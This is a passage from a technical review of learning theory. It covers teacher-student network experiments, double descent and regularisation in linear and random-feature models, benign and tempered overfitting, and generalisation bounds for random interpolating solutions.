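For equal and ±1 readouts, the exponential fitted better than the power law at all three thresholds and for both algorithms. For Gaussian readouts the results are inconclusive, and with Adam the power law fitted better at two of the three thresholds. The fits suggest that specialisation is much harder to reach when all units matter equally, but they cover too limited a range of dimensions to establish exponential growth.

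A lack of data does not explain the plateau. With equal readouts, the theory predicts that the Adam networks' specialisation transition is at n/d² = 0.22, so they had more than 20 times as many examples as they needed in principle to specialise. Adam's plateau is at an error of about 0.024, twice the unspecialised Bayes error of 0.012. This is about two thousand times the optimal error for the same amount of data, which is 0.000011.

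Students that also had to learn the readouts needed at least ten times as many Adam updates to specialise, although their final error could be lower. The lower error is consistent with Nguyen and Barbier's remark that their Adam students did worse with fixed readouts because they got stuck in local minima more often.

For weights of ±1, Barbier and colleagues used a simpler sampler, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes small changes to the weights and accepts or rejects each one. With discrete readouts, the sampler specialised only if it started at the teacher. An earlier paper by Barbier and colleagues describes the sampler as stuck in a glassy phase, which has very many metastable states.

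For one hidden layer, they also adapted a message-passing method that Maillard and colleagues had designed for quadratic activations. The method first estimates the linear component of the teacher and subtracts it from the labels. It then treats the cubic and higher components as extra noise and recovers the matrix S, using a spectral step that corrects the eigenvalues of a noisy estimate of S but keeps its eigenvectors. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and has no information about the teacher's individual weights. It cannot specialise, because it does not try to recover individual units. Its error matched the unspecialised prediction at every amount of data tested, even where Metropolis-Hastings did worse from a random start.

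Several algorithms reach the unspecialised solution without help, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the specialised one. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm can do better with discrete readouts.

With two hidden layers, the sampler can get stuck before it fully specialises. At n/d² = 4, with equal readouts and a random start, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo settled at an error of about 0.2. It had partly recovered the first layer but not the second, a state that matches one of the metastable solutions in the theory. It moved on towards full specialisation only at d = 50. Adam made less progress and stopped at the unspecialised error. The reason for this difference is unclear, because the Adam runs had much less label noise and Adam, unlike the sampler, had to learn the readouts.

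Pérez Ortiz and colleagues ran similar tests on narrow networks, using ordinary gradient descent and Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. Results from both methods matched the replica predictions for regression and classification, and gradient descent generalised as well as Langevin dynamics. In the hard phase, however, they too had to start the Langevin dynamics near the teacher to reach the specialised states.

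### Does a wider student help?

In practice, the student's width can differ from the teacher's. Barbier and colleagues used Adam to train wider ReLU students on 160,000 examples from a teacher with d = 200, k = 100 and equal readouts. The extra width reduced the error, but not through specialisation.

Widening the student has an effect similar to averaging the outputs of several separate students. The average of s independent posterior draws has an error of (1 + 1/s) times the Bayes error, because averaging divides the part due to the random draw by s. The factor is 2 for one draw and 1.2 for five. A student with 500 hidden units, five times the teacher's width, reached about the error predicted for the average of five unspecialised draws. More width can therefore lower the error towards the unspecialised Bayes error, but in these runs it did not bring the error below that level.

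Nguyen and Barbier found the opposite effect for students narrower than the teacher. Their teacher also had d = 200 and k = 100, but it used a tanh(2z) activation and readouts that fell as 1/i. They trained students with 10, 20, ..., 100 hidden units for 10,000 passes through the data and averaged the results over nine runs. With 40,000 examples, or two per teacher weight, a narrower student predicted better than one as wide as the teacher. As the width increased, the error first fell roughly as one over the width, as predicted, and then rose again.

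According to the theory, the rise occurs because student units beyond the effective width k_c have nothing left to learn and fit noise instead. In students with about k_c units, error followed both predicted scaling laws, falling as 1/√n while the students were still learning new units and as 1/n afterwards. The results were similar for readouts that fell as i^(−1.2).

Adam still fell short of the optimum. With large training sets, it failed to learn the weakest units, about 5% of the total, and its error fell more slowly than 1/n. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether the cause was a computational barrier or their training procedure, such as the learning rate or the number of passes. Adam still learned most of the units from a random start, which supports the idea that unequal features make specialisation easier.

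The two results on width are compatible because they come from different settings. In one, the students had at least as many units as the teacher, and all the teacher's units mattered equally. In the other, the students had at most as many units as the teacher, and most of the teacher's units were weak. Neither experiment tested whether a student much wider than the teacher would recover from overfitting when the teacher's units differ in strength.

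### How large is large enough?

The formulas hold in the limit of large d, while the simulations use d between 30 and 300. Part of the finite-size error comes from the linear component of the teacher. When n is of order d², the theory assumes that the student has learned this component perfectly. At finite d the student learns it imperfectly, and the remaining error is easy to calculate from the theory for n proportional to d.

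For an unspecialised tanh(2z) student with d = 150 and a label noise variance of 0.1, n/d² = 0.1 gives only 15 examples per input dimension and leaves about 2.7% of the linear component's variance unexplained. This adds 0.014 to a predicted error of 0.103, an increase of 14%. At n/d² = 1 the addition is only 0.0014. Networks of this size should therefore follow the theory closely at moderate amounts of data, but less well when data are scarce.

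Random readouts are another source of error, because a sample of 75 can differ noticeably from the theoretical distribution. In most runs, Barbier and colleagues removed this variation by giving each readout value its exact expected frequency, or by using evenly spaced quantiles of a Gaussian. This makes the comparison with theory cleaner, but randomly drawn teachers of the same size would scatter more around the predictions. In the Monte Carlo runs with quadratic and cubic components, the overlap of the matrices S still settled about 1% away from its predicted value. Either the finite size or the approximate treatment of S could be responsible.

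Other theories apply with far fewer examples. Pacelli, Ariosto, Rotondo and colleagues studied networks in which the number of examples n grows in proportion to the width, and Ariosto gives a closed formula for the regression error with one hidden layer. In this regime the network learns features only to a limited extent and behaves like an optimally regularised kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The simulations of Barbier and colleagues hardly test this theory, because d = 150, k = 75 and n = d² give 300 examples per hidden unit, whereas the theory assumes comparable numbers of examples and units. The theory also depends on the actual training set instead of an average over random teachers, so one can test it at finite width without inventing a teacher.

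### Structured inputs and MNIST images

Most of these simulations use inputs with independent Gaussian components. Barbier and colleagues extended the theory to correlated Gaussian inputs, but only for activations without a quadratic component. With d = 150 and a tanh(2z) activation, the sampling results agreed with the extended theory, and the correlations lowered the optimal error.

Barbier and colleagues then tried two sets of non-Gaussian inputs: Gaussian vectors passed through a random ReLU layer, and MNIST handwritten digits shrunk from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels to make sampling feasible. The smaller images give d = 144, so the 60,000 training images correspond to n/d² of about 2.9. For both sets, the error was close to the prediction for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, except on MNIST at small n/d². They attribute this deviation to a few directions in which the images vary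 much more than in all others, which the theory ignores because it depends only on the overall distribution of the covariance eigenvalues.

In the MNIST test, a random teacher network still generated the labels, so the students did not have to recognise digits. The result shows that, for this kind of teacher, image details beyond the covariance make little difference. A random network mixes all the pixels with random weights, so its output is approximately Gaussian for many kinds of input. Real digit labels depend on the shapes of particular strokes, which can differ between two sets of images with the same covariance. With real labels, there is also no teacher to start a sampler from and no known prior for calculating the optimal error.

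## Regularisation and double descent in exactly solved models

Experiments on overparameterised networks often vary the number of parameters without adjusting the regularisation, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the error comes from the number of parameters or from the unadjusted regularisation. The two effects can be separated in linear regression, because exact error formulas exist for both an unregularised learner and the Bayes-optimal learner.

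### One model, two estimators

A teacher with d weights w\* labels each input x with y = w\*·x/√d + noise. The teacher's weights and the input components are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the noise has variance σ². The student also has d weights. Its error is the mean squared difference between its output and the teacher's noiseless output, so a student that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

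The unregularised learner minimises the squared training error, and if several weight vectors reach the minimum, it takes the shortest one. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to this minimum-norm solution. Below α = 1 the solution is an interpolator, and above α = 1 it is ordinary least squares. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give its error for large d:

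α < 1: 1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α)

α > 1: σ²/(α − 1)

The term 1 − α is the part of the teacher that lies outside the n directions of the training inputs, where the student's weights are zero. The other terms come from the label noise and diverge as α approaches 1 from either side.

Ridge regression instead minimises the squared training error plus a penalty λ|w|². With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior is also Gaussian, and ridge regression with λ = σ² returns its mean. This is the Bayes-optimal estimate, and its error E solves

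E = 1/(1 + α/(σ² + E))

This is the fixed-point equation for matched generalised linear models, with E = 1 − q and q̂ = α/(σ² + E). The remaining error E in the other weights acts as extra label noise when estimating each weight.

The table gives both errors for σ² = 0.25.

| α | Minimum norm | Bayes-optimal (ridge, λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.39 |
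| 1.1 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

Increasing the data from α = 0.5 to α = 0.9 triples the minimum-norm learner's error, and between α = 0.75 and α = 1.25 this learner does worse than always predicting zero. At α = 1, both learners have the same data and one parameter per example, but the minimum-norm learner's error is infinite and the other's is 0.39. The peak therefore comes from the estimator, not from the number of parameters. In Bayesian terms, the minimum-norm learner is mismatched because it assumes the labels are noiseless.

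### Why the penalty removes the peak

The training inputs determine some combinations of weights much better than others, and the singular values of the input matrix, divided by √d, measure how well each is determined. For large d, the squares s of the non-zero singular values lie between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)², so some are close to zero only when α is close to 1.

Along a direction with squared singular value s, least squares has an error of σ²/s, while ridge regression with the best penalty has an error of σ²/(s + σ²). With σ² = 0.25, these errors are 0.25 and 0.20 for s = 1, and 25 and 0.96 for s = 0.01. When s is small, least squares fits the noise along that direction by dividing it by a very small number, whereas ridge regression keeps the weights close to zero.

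Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, used this formula to prove that more data never increase the average error of ridge regression with the best penalty. An additional example cannot reduce any singular value, and each term σ²/(s + σ²) falls as s grows. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs without a preferred direction, but it holds for any finite n and d and for every fixed teacher, whereas the general guarantee for matched learners concerns an average over teachers. The best penalty is the same for every n.

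The result does not hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and a noise level that depends on the input. In their experiments with convolutional networks, however, a well-chosen penalty also removed the peak.

### From the pseudo-inverse to double descent

Physicists knew about the peak long before deep learning. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues, who trained classifiers with minimum-norm regression, then known as the pseudo-inverse solution. Opper and colleagues showed theoretically in 1990 that the error falls on both sides of α = 1. These papers plotted the error against the amount of data. In 2000 Duin published similar curves for real data with the number of features on the horizontal axis.

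Belkin and colleagues made the phenomenon widely known in 2019 under the name double descent. As the model grows, the test error first falls, then rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training set, and then falls again. They found this shape for linear models, two-layer networks and random forests.

The early theory also found estimators without a peak. The error of the maximum-margin perceptron falls steadily with more data. Ridge regression on the labels of a noiseless sign perceptron is another example, and its best penalty is about 0.571 for every α, according to *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020). This number can be derived by splitting the label into a part proportional to z = w\*·x/√d, with variance 2/π, and a remainder with variance 1 − 2/π. The ratio of the second variance to the first, π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571, is the best penalty when the remainder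 is treated as noise.

But a learner that knows the labels are signs can use the remainder, which is not noise. The classification error of ridge regression therefore falls only as 0.24/√α, compared with 0.44/α for the Bayes-optimal learner. To reach an error of 1%, ridge regression needs about 580 examples per weight, while the Bayes-optimal learner needs 44. The right penalty removes the peak, but it makes ridge regression Bayes-optimal only if the model it assumes is also correct.

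The position and number of peaks depend on the loss and the norm. For logistic loss, the replica calculation in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) puts the peak where the two classes become linearly separable. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) describes networks with two peaks, one where n equals the input dimension and one where n equals the number of parameters. *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators* (2021) shows that interpolators that minimise the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm) often have more than two descents.

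### More parameters for the same task

In the regression example, changing d changes the task as well as the student. To vary the student alone, Hastie and colleagues considered a teacher with very many inputs and a student that receives only p of them. The missing inputs act as extra noise, so increasing p reduces this noise.

In one of their examples, the noise variance is a fifth of the signal variance, and the missing inputs account for a share (1 + p/n)^(−1.5) of the signal. Their formulas give the following errors, as a fraction of the signal variance:

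| Parameters per example, p/n | Minimum norm | Ridge with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.928 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.736 |
| 3.5 | 0.866 | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.928 | 0.922 |

The best minimum-norm student is overparameterised, with about 3.5 parameters per example. With the best penalty, a student with about one parameter per example does better than any unregularised student. Comparing only unregularised students would therefore wrongly suggest that the task calls for a large model.

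Extra parameters are more useful if each new input is another noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, because the measurement noise averages out as p grows. For such data, Hastie and colleagues found that the error keeps falling with p, and that for very large p the best penalty is zero.

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, found the same pattern in a model closer to a neural network. Their student is a random-feature model, which trains only the readouts of its k hidden units, so k can vary while the inputs and the task stay the same. Without a penalty, the error diverges at k = n even if the labels contain no noise, because a finite number of random features cannot represent the teacher exactly and the misfit acts as noise. Beyond this peak the error falls steadily and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features per example,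 but choosing the best penalty removes the peak.

### Regularisation without a penalty

The wide random-feature student predicts well without a penalty because its features act as one. Mei and Montanari call this "self-induced" regularisation. Predictions depend on the data through a kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs as the average product of their features. For ReLU features, apart from a constant, the linear component contributes 0.25 x·x′/d to the similarity of inputs x and x′. The nonlinear components have a total variance of 0.091. They contribute almost nothing to the similarity of two different inputs, which are nearly at right angles in high dimensions, but they add 0.091 to the similarity of an input with itself.

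Adding a constant to these diagonal entries has the same effect as a ridge penalty. A very wide ReLU student without an explicit penalty therefore predicts like linear ridge regression with λ = 0.091/0.25 ≈ 0.363. Although this student fits every noisy label, its error in the earlier example with α = 1 and σ² = 0.25 is about 0.398, close to the optimal 0.390. The linear interpolator has infinite error in that example.

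The built-in penalty is optimal when the noise variance is 0.363 times the signal variance, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.75. An additional penalty helps when there is more noise than this. When there is less, the built-in penalty is too strong, so the best non-negative additional penalty is zero, and a negative one can do better. In *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023), kernel regression on the outputs of a random tanh network reaches the Bayes-optimal error with a penalty of about −0.24.

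### Benign overfitting

An interpolator overfits benignly if it fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. For minimum-norm regression, whether this happens depends on how the variance of the inputs is distributed over directions. Suppose the teacher depends on m directions in which the inputs have variance 1, and the inputs have M further directions with a small, equal variance. If M is much larger than n, these low-variance directions add nearly the same constant to every diagonal entry of the kernel, as the higher components of the random features do.

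The student can then use the weak directions to fit the label noise. Any two inputs have almost unrelated components there, so what it memorises for one example barely affects its prediction for another. The noise increases the error by about

σ² × (m/n + n/M)

The first term is the usual error from estimating m weights, and the second is the error from memorising the noise. With n = 1,000, m = 10 and M = 100,000, the total is 0.02σ². The total variance of the weak directions must also be small compared with n, because it acts as a penalty on the strong directions and shrinks the signal if it is too large.

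Bartlett and colleagues proved general conditions of this kind in 2020, using effective ranks, which measure how many directions share the remaining variance. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates their result in terms of information. Every interpolator stores the label noise, and overfitting is benign if the interpolator's predictions on new inputs contain almost no information about that noise. Inputs with equal variance in all directions do not meet the conditions. At α = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25, the noise adds only 0.028 to the minimum-norm error, but the student misses 90% of the signal.

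Less is known about other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) establishes benign overfitting for some of them, but *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) still describes the general case as open.

The choice of norm can greatly affect generalisation even without noise. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers with p weights, of which only about n/(2 ln(p/n)) are non-zero, in the limit where p/n goes to infinity. It constructs a family of norms that combine the ℓ1 norm with the size of the largest weight. The student recovers the teacher exactly on one side of a critical value of the mixing parameter, but on the other side its error is as large as that of predicting zero, even though the training error is zero on both sides.

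Kur and colleagues connect this jump to grokking, where a network fits its training set early but starts to predict well only much later. Their theorem compares only final solutions, so it explains how such a change is possible but not when it happens during training. Their experiments with transformers on modular arithmetic agree qualitatively with the theory.

### When Gaussian features are good enough

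The features of a random-feature model are nonlinear functions of the inputs, so they are not Gaussian even if the inputs are. Most exact calculations nevertheless replace them with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. Each feature then becomes a constant plus a linear function of the input plus independent noise. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that this replacement leaves the training and generalisation errors unchanged. Mei and Montanari found it for ridge regression, and Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved it for a broader class of training problems.

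These proofs apply when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion to d, which is too little data to learn more than the linear component of the teacher. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) let both numbers grow as d², which is enough to learn the quadratic component. They found that the equivalence then fails if the teacher depends on only a few directions and either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

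A teacher with output (u·x)² − 1, where u is a unit vector, shows why. A student that has learned this function outputs a positive value for 31.7% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive half the time. This difference does not affect a squared loss, which depends only on means and covariances, but it does affect a classification error. If the teacher's quadratic component is instead spread over many directions, its output is close to Gaussian and the equivalence holds.

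Wen and colleagues corrected the theory by treating the few directions that matter to the teacher exactly and replacing only the rest with Gaussian variables. They proved that this gives the correct errors for a large class of teachers and losses. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows another exception, in which minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolators can behave very differently on Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

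### Infinitely wide networks

A Bayesian learner that also trains the hidden weights becomes a kernel method if its network is wide enough. When all the weights of a network with one hidden layer are drawn from the prior, the output for a given input is a sum of k independent terms, one for each hidden unit. By the central limit theorem, the outputs for any fixed set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as k grows, with covariances given by a fixed kernel. The prior over functions therefore converges to a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions determined by its mean and kernel.

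The network's output distribution quickly approaches a Gaussian as the width k grows. For ReLU units and Gaussian readouts, its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, is 15/k, or 0.01 at k = 1,500. Doubling the width from there would double the number of parameters but hardly change the distribution over functions, so it would add almost no effective freedom. For a fixed training set, the posterior average converges to kernel ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance. This penalty remains even when the parameters outnumber the examples, which is why a huge Bayesian network need not overfit.

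The disadvantage is that the kernel is fixed in advance. Barbier and colleagues point out that such networks do not learn features suited to the task, so they need ever larger training sets to fit the teacher's higher components.

The limit also assumes that the width k is much larger than n, but Ariosto notes that the two are usually comparable in practice. When they are comparable, the data change the scale of the kernel. This is easiest to see for linear hidden units with Gaussian weights. Given the readouts v, the network's output is exactly a Gaussian process with kernel QK, where K is the infinite-width kernel and Q = |v|²/k. Under the prior, Q is close to 1. But if n and k are comparable, the n labels contain about as much information about the scale as the k readouts do, so they can shift Q.

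For noiseless labels and n < d, the most probable value of Q solves

Q² + (n/k − 1)Q = (n/k)S

where S is the average squared size of the labels relative to what the kernel K predicts. If S = 4, the labels are twice as large as expected. A network with k = 10n then has Q ≈ 1.23, one with k = n has Q = 2, and a much narrower one has Q close to 4. Li and Sompolinsky developed the theory of this rescaling for deep linear networks in 2021, and Pacelli and colleagues extended it to nonlinear activations in 2023 with a Gaussian approximation.

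Multiplying the kernel by Q has the same effect on the average prediction as dividing the ridge penalty by Q. Finite width in a single-output network therefore makes the strength of the regularisation depend on the data, but it does not change which functions the kernel favours. This is consistent with the resemblance between such networks and optimally regularised kernel methods. The limitation may be specific to fully connected networks, since Barbier and colleagues note that convolutional networks can learn more informative features from a similar amount of data.

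## How well a random interpolating solution generalises

Work on double descent and benign overfitting usually studies interpolators chosen by a fixed rule, such as taking the shortest weight vector that fits the data. A Gibbs learner at β → ∞ instead draws a student at random from all those that fit the data. If most of these students predict well, the architecture and the data are enough to explain generalisation. Otherwise, training must select unusually good ones.

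### The prior mass of the target

Let p be the fraction of the prior that computes the target function exactly. Suppose the examples arrive one at a time, and before each one the learner draws a new student from those that fit all the earlier examples. Let Vₜ be the prior mass of the students that fit the first t examples. A share Vₜ₊₁/Vₜ of these students also gets the next label right, so the probability of an error is

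eₜ = 1 − Vₜ₊₁/Vₜ ≤ ln(Vₜ/Vₜ₊₁)

When one adds these bounds over n examples, all the intermediate volumes cancel. V₀ is 1, and Vₙ never falls below p, because students that compute the target fit every example. Therefore

e₀ + e₁ + ... + eₙ₋₁ ≤ ln(1/Vₙ) ≤ ln(1/p)

and the average error over the n predictions is at most ln(1/p)/n. For p = 2^(−8000), the learner makes at most 5,545 errors on average, however long it continues. Over n = 50,000 examples, that is an error rate of at most 0.11. Keeping the exact logarithm, −ln(1 − eₜ), gives the slightly sharper bound 1 − p^(1/n), or 10.5%.

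The argument assumes nothing about the inputs and does not require the target to be a typical draw from the prior. It also gives no false guarantee when the labels are random. Each random label lowers log₂ Vₙ by at least one on average, so Vₙ is at most about 2^(−n), and the bound is no better than guessing. The bound can therefore be useful for one target and useless for another, even with the same architecture.

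The average includes early predictions, which the learner makes with little data, so it does not bound the error of the final student. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a bound that does. One can obtain a random interpolator by drawing students from the prior until one fits. This takes at most 1/p draws on average, so the learner in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p candidates that it drew up before seeing the data. The classical bound for a finite class then applies, with 1/p in place of the number of students. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε if n is larger than

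(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

For the same p and n, a random interpolator has an error below 11.2% with probability at least 99%. For nearly every training set, fewer than one interpolator in 10³² has an error of 12% or more.

### Small teachers inside large students

These bounds are useful only if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that very many weight settings of a large student network compute the same function as a small teacher, so a uniform prior over weights strongly favours the functions that small networks can compute.

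Suppose every weight takes one of four values, including zero. The teacher has 300 inputs and 10 hidden units. The student has the same 300 inputs but 1,000 hidden units, which gives it 301,000 weights. The student computes the teacher's function if ten of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the other 990 have readouts of zero. This fixes 3,000 incoming weights and all 1,000 readouts, while the remaining 297,000 incoming weights can take any of the four values. The prior mass p is therefore at least 4^(−4000), or 2^(−8000), the value in the example above.

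The student has six weights for each of the 50,000 examples, yet the bound on its error is about 11%. A bound based on the total number of possible students would exceed 100% until n reached about 417,000. Doubling the student's width adds another 301,000 weights but only 1,000 constraints, and the bound rises from 11.1% to 13.9%. For one hidden layer and Q possible values per weight, the general formula is

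ln(1/p) ≤ (dk* + k) ln Q

where k* is the teacher's width and k is the student's.

In deeper networks, each copied unit must also have zero weights on its inputs from the silent units in the layer below. If both layers have 10 units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, this requires about 10,000 constraints. The number falls to about 2,100 if every unit has its own adjustable scale, as in networks with batch normalisation, because setting the scale to zero switches off the whole unit. The bound then depends on the student's width only through its number of units, not its number of weights.

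Buzaglo and colleagues also calculated how small a teacher would have to be to explain results on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs. For ResNet50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters and a test error of 25%, the teacher could have only 5% as many channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether a network that small can classify the photographs correctly, so the explanation remains unconfirmed for ImageNet.

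With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher have zero prior mass, so the bound must use the mass of approximate copies instead. For networks with one hidden layer, Buzaglo and colleagues replaced the number of weight values with a margin, which measures how far the teacher's weights can move without changing a label. For Gaussian inputs, the margin was so small that the bound was no better than for weights stored at ordinary numerical precision.

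Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Their students fit real-valued labels to within a small tolerance. Up to logarithms, the probability of a larger error on a new input is at most of order

(teacher width × teacher depth × student width × student depth)/n

If the teacher is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep and the student is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, the numerator is 300,000, while the student has about ten million weights. The teacher's depth matters because a small change in one layer can grow in every later layer.

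When labels are real-valued and noiseless, a random interpolating solution can have zero generalisation error. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) studied this case for networks with smooth activations such as tanh in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*. Each label gives one equation for the weights, which in general lowers the dimension of the set of interpolators by one, until only weights that compute the same function as the teacher remain. The number of examples needed to reach this point is at most the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of these equivalent weights, plus one.

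If the weights in the earlier example are continuous and the activation is tanh, this gives 301,000 − 297,000 + 1 = 4,001 examples. The 4,000 constraints are the same as before, but a real number with unlimited precision can carry far more information than a class label. We can therefore infer little from this result about rounded or noisy labels.

### Fitting wrong labels

If some labels are wrong, even a perfect copy of the teacher fails to fit the data. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) constructed a student that does fit such data, for deep networks with threshold units and weights of 0 or 1. One part of the student copies the teacher, a second part memorises which training labels are wrong, and two further layers reverse the copy's output on those examples.

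If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, listing the wrong ones takes about nH(ε) bits, where H(ε) is the entropy of a single flip in bits. The memorising part needs only slightly more weights than the list has bits, so Vₙ is at least about 2^(−nH(ε)). The volume argument then limits the average error to about 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), or 28% for ε = 10%.

Harel and colleagues proved a much sharper result for label flips that are independent of the input. The error on new noisy labels approaches 2ε(1 − ε). For ε = 10%, this is 18%, while the best possible error is 10%. They call this tempered overfitting because the interpolator does worse than the optimum but much better than guessing.

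The formula can be understood by treating the interpolators as a group. The share of surviving students that output a given label acts as a probability forecast for that label. If the flips are random, every forecaster loses at least H(ε) bits per example on average, and only a forecast of exactly ε for the wrong label achieves this minimum. The construction shows that the interpolators lose barely more than this. On most new inputs, about 10% of them must therefore contradict the teacher, so a single randomly drawn interpolator mispredicts a noisy label with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. By the same reasoning, a majority vote over all interpolators would nearly always agree with the teacher and come close to the optimal error of 10%, although the theorem covers only single students.

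The theorem requires at least 16 layers, each wider than about n^(3/4), and the number of units must be small compared with n. For n = 50,000 examples, the minimum width is above 3,300, so a network with 16 layers would have about as many units as there are examples. The result therefore applies to extremely large data sets.

Madhow and Wang also allow wrong labels, and an adversary may choose which ones to corrupt, but their bound then contains the fraction of wrong labels multiplied by the student's width. For a student with 1,000 units per layer, the bound is uninformative unless far fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

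### Prior mass near the target

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the prior mass near the target instead of exactly on it. Let V(ε) be the prior mass of students whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. For small ε it behaves, apart from logarithmic factors, like

V(ε) ~ ε^c

The exponent c is the learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold (usually written λ). Its formal definition uses the function ζ(s), the average of (excess loss)^s over the prior. If V(ε) = ε^c for ε between 0 and 1, then ζ(s) = c/(s + c), which becomes infinite at s = −c. In general, −c is the largest value of s at which ζ(s), suitably extended to negative s, becomes infinite.

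If the best student is unique and the loss grows quadratically in every direction, students with excess loss below ε lie within a distance of order √ε of it, so with D parameters the coefficient is D/2. Directions in which the loss does not change add nothing to the coefficient. For example, if a student has output abx and the target is zero, the loss is proportional to (ab)², which vanishes whenever a or b is zero. The coefficient is ½, compared with 1 for a regular model with two parameters.

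For the network with 301,000 continuous weights and a smooth activation, at most 4,000 directions lead away from the set of copies. The coefficient is therefore at most 2,000 instead of 150,500.

The Gibbs posterior connects the coefficient to the amount of data. Students with an excess loss well above 1/n have little weight, so Z is roughly V(1/n), and

−ln Z ≈ c ln n

apart from the loss of the best student. One more example therefore adds about c/n. For the noiseless sign perceptron, the error is proportional to the angle from the teacher, so V(ε) shrinks as ε^(d−1) and each new label provides about d/n nats. By the volume argument, the Gibbs learner's error is then at most about 1/α when α is large. The replica calculation gives 0.625/α.

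Watanabe's theory keeps the number of parameters fixed while n goes to infinity, so it does not directly describe networks with more parameters than examples. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bounded the excess loss at finite n by a term of order c ln(n)/n and applied the result to matrix completion and ReLU networks. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses a local version of the learning coefficient, which measures only the prior mass around a chosen region of parameter space. The local version is closer to actual training, because a training algorithm ends in one region.

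### The dispute about abundance

In the small-teacher results, the data are plentiful compared with the number of constraints that define the teacher. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, studied what happens when the data are not plentiful. They sampled 10,000 random linear interpolators for each of several sets of training images. Each image had 784 pixels, so each classifier had 784 weights.

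With 350 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, nearly all the interpolators classified at least 95% of new images correctly. In telling shirts from trousers, about 60% of them reached 95% accuracy and nearly all reached 92%. Theisen and colleagues also added deliberately misleading examples to find interpolators that misclassified almost every test image. A random draw practically never finds one of these, so a worst-case bound gives little information about typical interpolators.

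As the models grew, the errors also clustered ever more tightly around one value. Theisen and colleagues conjectured that this happens in general, and derived the value for a simplified case. They multiplied each input by its label, scaled the result to length 1, and assumed that every two of these vectors have the same inner product ρ. The typical error is then

(1 − ρ)/(nρ)

which falls to zero as the data increase.

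Chen and El Alaoui proved the conjecture for linear classifiers on data from two Gaussian classes and on data with logistic labels. The result holds for a fixed signal-to-noise ratio λ and small enough α = n/d. They prove a large-deviation principle in which the fraction of interpolators whose overlap with the teacher is near R is approximately exp(−d × I(R)), where I is zero at one typical overlap and positive everywhere else. All but an exponentially small fraction of interpolators therefore perform almost equally well. The proof relies on convexity because a uniform draw from the interpolators is mismatched to this teacher.

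A typical interpolator performs poorly, however. Chen and El Alaoui simulated two efficient algorithms with d = 3000 and λ = 1: gradient descent on the logistic loss, and a convex program that searches for the interpolator most closely aligned with the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. For both kinds of data and every α tested between 0.01 and 1, both algorithms came clearly closer to the teacher than a typical interpolator would. Only an exponentially small fraction of interpolators does as well, so Chen and El Alaoui conclude that good interpolators are "exceedingly rare".

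The assumption of equal inner products explains most of the disagreement. In the model of two Gaussian classes, the inner product of two inputs, each multiplied by its label, is λ plus a random term of order √d. With λ = 1 and d = 3000, the random term is about 55 times as large as λ, so the inner products are far from equal. The assumption requires λ to be much larger than √d, so the distance between the class centres must grow with the dimension. At a fixed λ, the formula for the typical error becomes approximately 1/(αλ), which gives an impossible error of 200% for α = 0.5 and λ = 1.

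The two papers also compare typical interpolators with different baselines. Theisen and colleagues use the worst interpolators, and Chen and El Alaoui use the solutions an efficient algorithm finds. For two digits that are easy to tell apart, a typical interpolator can be accurate even if training would find a better one.

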